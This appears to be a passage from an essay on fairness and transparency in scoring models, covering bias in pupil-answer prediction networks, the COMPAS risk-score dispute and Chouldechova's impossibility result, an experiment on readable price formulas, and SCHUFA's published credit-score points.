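The newest results concern neural networks that estimate the chance that a pupil's next answer will be right. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions. All four predicted less well for pupils entitled to free school meals or similar support, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The gap was widest for the most accurate network. When the researchers removed the part of that network that estimates each question's difficulty, both the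 extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared.

Dang and colleagues also analysed Open University assignments, where they had to decide what mark counted as a correct answer. All four networks showed a gender gap in accuracy when the mark was 70, and none did when it was 60. At 40, the official pass mark, the gap came back and was larger. The size of the bias measured in an audit can therefore depend on a choice the auditor makes.

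Few studies look at which students get to move on. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* does, but it groups students by past performance instead of by demographic group. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter reached the cut-off 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter. Stricter cut-offs did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance, and where they seemed to, one reason was that few weak students had passed. Raising the cut-off, which works for Doroudi and Brunskill's simulated students, may therefore just keep weaker students from reaching new material.

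### Why COMPAS could look both fair and biased

In tutoring, the unequal results come largely from a model that fits some students badly, but in criminal justice, two groups can face unequal errors even when a score predicts equally well for both. The best-known dispute is over the risk score COMPAS. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both races.

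Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her result links four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends.
- Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.

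The last of these follows from the other three:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision for both, it can't also have both equal miss rates and equal false positive rates, unless it makes no errors of one kind. For example, if each group has 1,000 people and the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both, its false positive rates must differ.

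| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Others rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In the Broward County data that ProPublica used, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

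How much this matters depends on what a high rating leads to. If a high rating means 30 days in jail and a low rating means none, people in group A who would not have reoffended spend an average of 12 days there, compared with five for those in group B. If a high rating leads to useful help, group A gets more help. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

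A tool can have equal error rates for two groups if its precision differs between them. Suppose the miss rate stays at 40% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups. Then 75% of people rated high risk in group A reoffend, compared with 56% in group B. A judge who sees "high risk" should therefore be more worried about the person from group A.

Chouldechova's formula does not rule out combining equal error rates with calibration, because calibrated scores can differ in precision between groups at a given cut-off. But *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) concludes that the two aims conflict in most cases, even when only a weighted sum of the error rates must match between groups. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Vijaykumar (2020) worked out when the two aims are compatible and built calibrated scores from the COMPAS data with equal error rates between groups.

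### Whether error rates should be equal

Some critics think ProPublica measured the wrong thing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's higher false positive rate does not by itself show whether the group faces a stricter cut-off, which would be discrimination, or has a higher base rate.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that equalising the rates means using different cut-offs for different groups, regardless of their members' interests. A court could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by lowering the cut-off for that group. This would label as high risk another 160 people who would not have reoffended, and would help nobody in group A. Raising the cut-off for group A would spare some of its members a needless penalty, but the court would also release some people in group A who posed a higher risk than people it detained in group B.

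This is a strong argument against treating equal false positive rates as a goal in themselves. It is a weaker defence of COMPAS, because the base rates come from arrests. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, but police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only three in five in group B. The recorded base rates would then be 50% and 30%, as in the table. A score fitted to those records could predict arrests equally well for both groups while understating how often people in group B reoffend.

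The argument also takes the cut-off as given. *Fairness in machine learning* accepts that even a calibrated tool can wrong people if it exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. If a court sets the cut-off for detention too low, the group with the higher base rate usually suffers most.

### Separate parameters and equal treatment

When one set of numbers suits some people better than others, the obvious remedy is to use several, but many people object if the sets correspond to race or sex. The kidney equation had a separate multiplier for Black patients until campaigners got it removed. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in force since November 2026, bars sex and age from the credit scores it covers, even where they would help to predict default. A person can reasonably resent getting a worse score because of how other members of their group behave.

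Leaving out group membership has drawbacks too. In a credit-lending test, Vijaykumar found that his method increased both the lender's profit and creditworthy people's chance of getting a loan, compared with omitting sensitive characteristics. Someone who cares mainly about who gets a loan would probably support the method, while someone who thinks lenders should never consider sex could accept the result and still oppose it.

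Individual parameters avoid much of this objection, because tutoring software can infer a learning rate from a student's own answers without data on the student's race or income. The software would still treat two students differently even if they gave the same answers on a skill. With Doroudi and Brunskill's parameters and a cut-off of 0.95, a student classified as fast can stop after four right answers in a row, while one classified as slow must give five. The extra question is a small burden, and it gives better evidence that the student knows the skill.

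There are better reasons for caution. A student who is slow at fractions may be quick at geometry, but a model with one learning rate per student would apply the rate estimated from fractions to geometry too. More practice also leaves less time for new topics. Stinar and colleagues cite a study by Prihar and colleagues in which a lower mastery cut-off increased learning because students got through more material.

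Separate parameters for each person can also make a model harder to read. With two candidate learning rates, a teacher could check the estimate in a spreadsheet. For a large set of candidates, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest approximating the answer by random sampling, which a parent could not reproduce by hand. A school may have to choose between a simple formula that suits some pupils badly and a more complicated one that suits more of them.

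### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Developers can use existing answers to check whether students learn at different rates. To find out whether a shared learning rate harms slow learners, they would need to test students some weeks after the software marked a skill as mastered and report the results by group. ALEKS already tests students on topics they have mastered, so this is practical. A trial that randomly assigned students to shared or individual parameters could measure how much each group learned and how long it took. The studies of real students described here used neither method, and the evidence for individual parameters comes from simulations that assume students learn as BKT describes.

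Surveys of crime victims could help show how far differences in arrest rates reflect policing, at least for offences with a victim who can describe the offender. If the gap between two groups were much smaller in the surveys than in arrest data, both sides of the COMPAS dispute would have to redo their calculations, because precision and error rates both depend on who counts as a reoffender.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Teachers could know exactly how fast every pupil learns and still disagree about whether a slow learner should do 99 questions to reach the level a classmate reaches in 49. Similarly, judges who knew every defendant's true risk could disagree about whether harmless people in one group should face a greater chance of jail than harmless people in another.

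## What people understand when the formula is published

A teacher can object to a guess rate, or a defendant to the points for a pending charge, only after noticing that something is wrong with the number. Defenders of readable models expect a visible formula to help people notice. Researchers at Microsoft tested this with a formula short enough to memorise. In March 2026, the credit bureau SCHUFA published the points behind a new score for almost every adult in Germany.

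### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, usually with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting figure, and it explained 82% of the variation in prices.

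The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some to see the model's formula and others to see only its predictions, as with a black box. They also varied whether the model used two features or eight, with the longer version adding facts such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

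After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers could therefore measure separately how well people understood the calculation and how they used the result.

The two-feature model was simulatable in Lipton's terms, and people who saw its formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its figures.

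People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them, and made the largest errors in price. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in the first two experiments. One weight in that formula was negative, so an extra room lowered the predicted price. This was statistically sound because the model also counted bedrooms, but it may have confused people.

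### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The researchers chose the last two apartments because the formula would overprice them. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Both apartments had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three.

People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot that the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment was inflated, yet their estimates stayed closer to it than those of people who saw the black box. On the two-bathroom apartment, which was real, people with no model made better estimates than people with one.

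The researchers wondered whether New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, and got much the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way. People moved about as far with the simple formula as with the eight-feature black box, and telling them that the black box's figures came from a human expert made no difference. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse than the others at resisting the inflated prices.

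One explanation was that readers of the formula were too busy with its numbers to look closely at the apartment, and that making their own estimate first forced them to look. To test this, the researchers showed some of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The most extreme apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula valued it at about $260,000 more than an ordinary 788-square-foot one-bedroom apartment that participants also saw.

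Without the warning, readers of the formula again stayed closer to the absurd price than people with the black box did. When people saw the warning, their estimates improved and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Courts could try something similar, such as software that warns a judge when a defendant's two failures to appear on the PSA come from a single missed morning in court. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They had not tested these ideas in real decisions.

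The participants were not property experts, and they received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful work. A regulator with a month to examine a model is in a very different position. The researchers themselves read the formula, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the trap apartments to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped people who were looking for faults in the model, even though it hindered those who were pricing one apartment after another.

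### Understanding a rule and disagreeing with it

These experiments tested whether people understood a calculation and noticed when it went wrong. To catch the three-bathroom error, a participant had to make the factual judgment that buyers of a one-bedroom apartment will not pay much for a third bathroom. Nobody asked participants whether sale price was the right thing to predict, or whether overpricing an apartment was worse than underpricing it.

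Judges in Virginia provide better evidence of how people respond to a model's premises. When they sentence people for certain nonviolent crimes, they see a worksheet that estimates the risk of reoffending by adding up points, with extra points for youth. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported in 2019 that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk. This fits a long-standing practice of treating young people as less to blame.

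The judges could have accepted the prediction and still departed from it, because a 19-year-old can be more likely than a 40-year-old to reoffend and yet deserve a shorter sentence. The study measured only sentences, so it cannot show whether the judges had thought about the points for youth or had simply looked at the defendant's age.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The man who sued SCHUFA over his 2023 letter had received a list of data types with plus and minus signs. SCHUFA promises that people can calculate the new score themselves "without any statistical expertise". The score runs from 100 to 999, and higher is better. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the twelve criteria and their points.

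| Criterion | Points | How to get the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more |
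| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or at most three years left |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | Have one, or guarantee one |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Have passed one |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | None, or more than two years old |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | A loan repaid as agreed |

An inquiry is a company's request to SCHUFA for information about someone's credit. Someone who has settled a payment default gets 100 points for the first criterion, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. Someone with an open default gets no score, and the company that made the inquiry learns of the default.

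Readers can use the table to check some of SCHUFA's statements. SCHUFA says inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the score it had been selling to banks. The two criteria that involve inquiries are worth up to 117 + 99 = 216 points out of 999, or 22%, which is close to SCHUFA's figure.

The old scores used around 100 criteria. SCHUFA says it reduced the number and made each criterion's effect on the score easy for everyone to understand. If the longer list predicted default better, some applicants now get a less accurate score because of the simplification. Testing both versions on the same borrowers would show how many applicants this affects.

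### A first credit card

People without a credit card get 24 points on the criterion for age of oldest card. A person who takes out a first card drops to 0. The points rise to 14 after six months and 23 after a year, then don't increase again until two years, so for the first two years the new cardholder has fewer points than if she had never applied. The card is worth 59 points after five years, 74 after ten and 81 after fifteen.

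SCHUFA explains that it can only tell over time whether people handle the extra payment obligation of a credit card responsibly. An old card is evidence that they have, while someone without a card gets 24 points because there is no credit risk. Debit and prepaid cards don't count.

SCHUFA discloses more than the formula, because it gives a reason along with the points. The reason explains why an old card is better than a new one. It is less convincing about people with no card, who can't fall behind on a card bill but can still default on a phone contract. It also doesn't explain how many points each group gets. People without a card get 24 points, and people who have had one for a year get 23. If the points follow default records, as on an ordinary scorecard, otherwise similar people in these two groups must default about equally often. SCHUFA's page on the criterion gives no default rates,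 so readers can't check whether they do.

SCHUFA has a similar rule for bank contracts, which include credit cards. Suppose a student has a current account without an overdraft and has never borrowed. She gets 18 points for having no bank contract and 24 for having no credit card. If she takes out a card and nothing else, her points for the two criteria change as follows.

| Age of the card | Points for oldest card | Points for oldest bank contract | Total |
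|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| One year | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Ten years | 74 | 49 | 123 |
| Twenty years | 81 | 69 | 150 |

Other criteria may change as well. If the bank checks her identity for the first time, she gains 38 points, but she can lose points for applying under the criterion for new accounts and cards. To predict the effect of one credit card, she has to look up four of the twelve rules. The arithmetic is simple, but she could easily miss a rule.

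### People who could not reconstruct their score

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, examined complaints about the new score that its members' advice centres had recorded between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) explains that these are detailed accounts of especially striking cases and can't show how common any problem is. The federation also campaigns for stricter rules on scoring. Its earlier paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, had already criticised how SCHUFA dealt with people's questions. The cases still help show what kinds of difficulty people had.

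Some people could not work out how they had got their score. One person in Saxony could not tell which factors had changed his rating or how to improve it. Another, in Bavaria, sent SCHUFA specific questions and received a general explanation. Several had dropped from one of the top ratings to "good" or lower, although their finances had not changed. A person in Hesse complained that their score had risen under the old system and crashed a day later under the new one.

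The published points could help the person in Saxony decide what to do next, but they can't explain a drop between the two systems. People can add up their new score, but to see what changed, they would also need the weights behind the old one. SCHUFA told people that the two scores are not directly comparable, which is true but doesn't tell them why their rating fell from "excellent" to "acceptable".

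The analysis does not record whether these people had looked at the points table, and many Germans probably haven't. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported a survey from the time of the launch in which most people had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked. The survey came too early to show how well people understand the new version.

One complaint shows how publication can help someone find a mistake without helping them correct it. A resident of Lower Saxony disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his current address. Few people would check that entry unless they knew it could be worth 94 points. SCHUFA did not tell him where its information came from, and offered to correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of residence at his own expense.

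### People who understood a criterion and rejected it

Other people knew why they had lost points and thought the rule was wrong. Someone in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others objected to losing points for changing banks to avoid fees, or for comparing electricity and phone contracts and switching to cheaper ones. Some disliked that a shop's credit inquiry can lower their score even if they pay the bill on time. A few felt they had to stay with expensive providers to protect their scores.

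Anyone can check such complaints against the table, and some are stronger than others. Under SCHUFA's rules for inquiries from outside banking, a person loses no points for the first inquiry in a year and 28 points for the second, and several inquiries within 28 days count as one. Someone who changes electricity supplier once a year therefore loses no points under this criterion if there are no other inquiries.

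Changing banks is riskier. A customer whose only bank contract is 20 years old has 69 points for it. If he closes the account and SCHUFA is no longer allowed to count it, his new account starts at 0. The federation's analysis notes that data protection rules can prevent the permanent use of ended contracts, and that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

A person in Baden-Württemberg thought the credit card rule meant that the longer people lived on credit, the better. This is partly a misunderstanding, because the criterion counts how long someone has had a card, not how long they have been in debt, and a person without a card starts ahead of someone with a new one. But the score does favour borrowers somewhat. Someone who has never had a credit card, an instalment loan or a mortgage can get at most 24 points instead of 81, 9 instead of 19, and 0 instead of 55, so they can't score more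 than 877 even after 20 years with the same bank and at the same address.

SCHUFA defends the points for mortgages on the grounds that people with mortgages default less often, partly because a bank has already checked their finances in detail. This may well be true, yet the points may still be unfair to a tenant who would have passed the same check but has never wanted to buy a home. More data on defaults could confirm the pattern without settling whether the points are fair.

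A man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts felt harmed by his SCHUFA score of 695. Adding up the points would not have helped him much, because he objects to what SCHUFA leaves out. None of the twelve criteria covers savings or income. There is a good case for leaving them out, since a credit bureau could count his savings only if it knew his bank balance, and many people would object to that more strongly than he objects to his score. Banks can ask applicants about their savings and income directly.

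A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that the score treated normal features of being young as risks. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion. But if he took out his first bank contract and his first credit card at 18, he gets 23 of the 69 points for the contract and fewer than 59 of the 81 for the card. He could not have earned the missing points, more than 68 in total, by now through careful behaviour. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the "good" or "excellent" range and that scores can improve quickly. Both can be right, because a young person can have a good score and still lose points for being young. Publishing the formula made this dispute much clearer, since anyone can count the missing points, but it did not settle whether the score should depend so heavily on time.

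### Scores that people do not see

SCHUFA calls the new score completely transparent and says that people and companies now see the same number. Many companies don't use it yet. It replaces six older industry-specific scores, and SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch because banks generally need to notify their supervisor and get approval first. SCHUFA expected about half of its customers, but only 25 of the 100 largest, to be using the new score by the end of 2026. A person can calculate her score correctly, apply for a loan, and be turned down because of a different score.

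In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that this would be more than a temporary problem. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises their findings. Since the summer of 2025, SCHUFA has also offered lenders a separate score for mortgages, which they request about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get further information from a pool of 40 criteria. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, adds that the mortgage score uses different features and weights and that SCHUFA plans more special scores. According to the commentary, the extra information includes how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases.

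SCHUFA denied breaking a promise. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new one was meant to replace only the six industry scores. The federation of consumer organisations and AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, objected that people can't follow the additional assessments in the same way.

Lenders have a good reason to want a separate mortgage score. IT Finanzmagazin says a bank would be foolish to judge a €500,000 home loan in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan, and it criticises how SCHUFA handled the matter, not the separate score itself. But that need does not explain why applicants can't see the mortgage model's points. The model gets only about 16,000 requests a year, compared with 68 million people in SCHUFA's records, but a mortgage is usually the largest loan a person ever takes out. An applicant can see that having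 a mortgage is worth 55 points on the published score, but not the points that help decide whether she gets one.

The new law may help. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). In June, vzbv was still asking whether the new rules would reliably cover every score that companies buy from outside providers.

### Before and after a move

Suppose a 50-year-old man who has never borrowed has 877 points, the most he can get. He is thinking of leaving the flat where he has lived for 20 years, which would lower his score by 94 points. If his new electricity and phone companies each make an inquiry, more than 28 days apart, he would lose another 28 points, leaving him with 755. He can work this out before he signs the lease. If SCHUFA later gives him 727, he knows that something else has changed or that an entry is wrong, and he can ask for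 a copy of his data to find out which.

Publication helps with this kind of oversight. It also helps consumer groups and journalists, who can count the points that a young person can't earn or compare SCHUFA's statements with its table. They can also search the rules for cases that will go wrong, as the researchers who invented the three-bathroom apartment did. Publication is less helpful to a bank clerk who handles 50 applications a day and may not notice that an applicant's low score comes entirely from moving house for a better job.

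The man can't tell from the points whether people who have just moved default more often, or by how much. To find out, he would need SCHUFA's payment records or the findings of an independent body that had examined them. He also can't tell whether 755 is enough for the loan he wants, because each company decides for itself whom to accept.

The table does not give the cut-off, the number that would most interest anyone who thinks value judgments enter only there. A customer who learned that his bank requires 700 points still could not tell how the bank weighs a default against a lost customer. SCHUFA replaced percentages with points to make the score easier to understand, so he would also need to know what share of people with 700 points fail to pay. If that share were 4%, the cut-off rule would imply that the bank treats a default as 24 times as bad as a lost customer. If it were 10%, the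 ratio would be 9.
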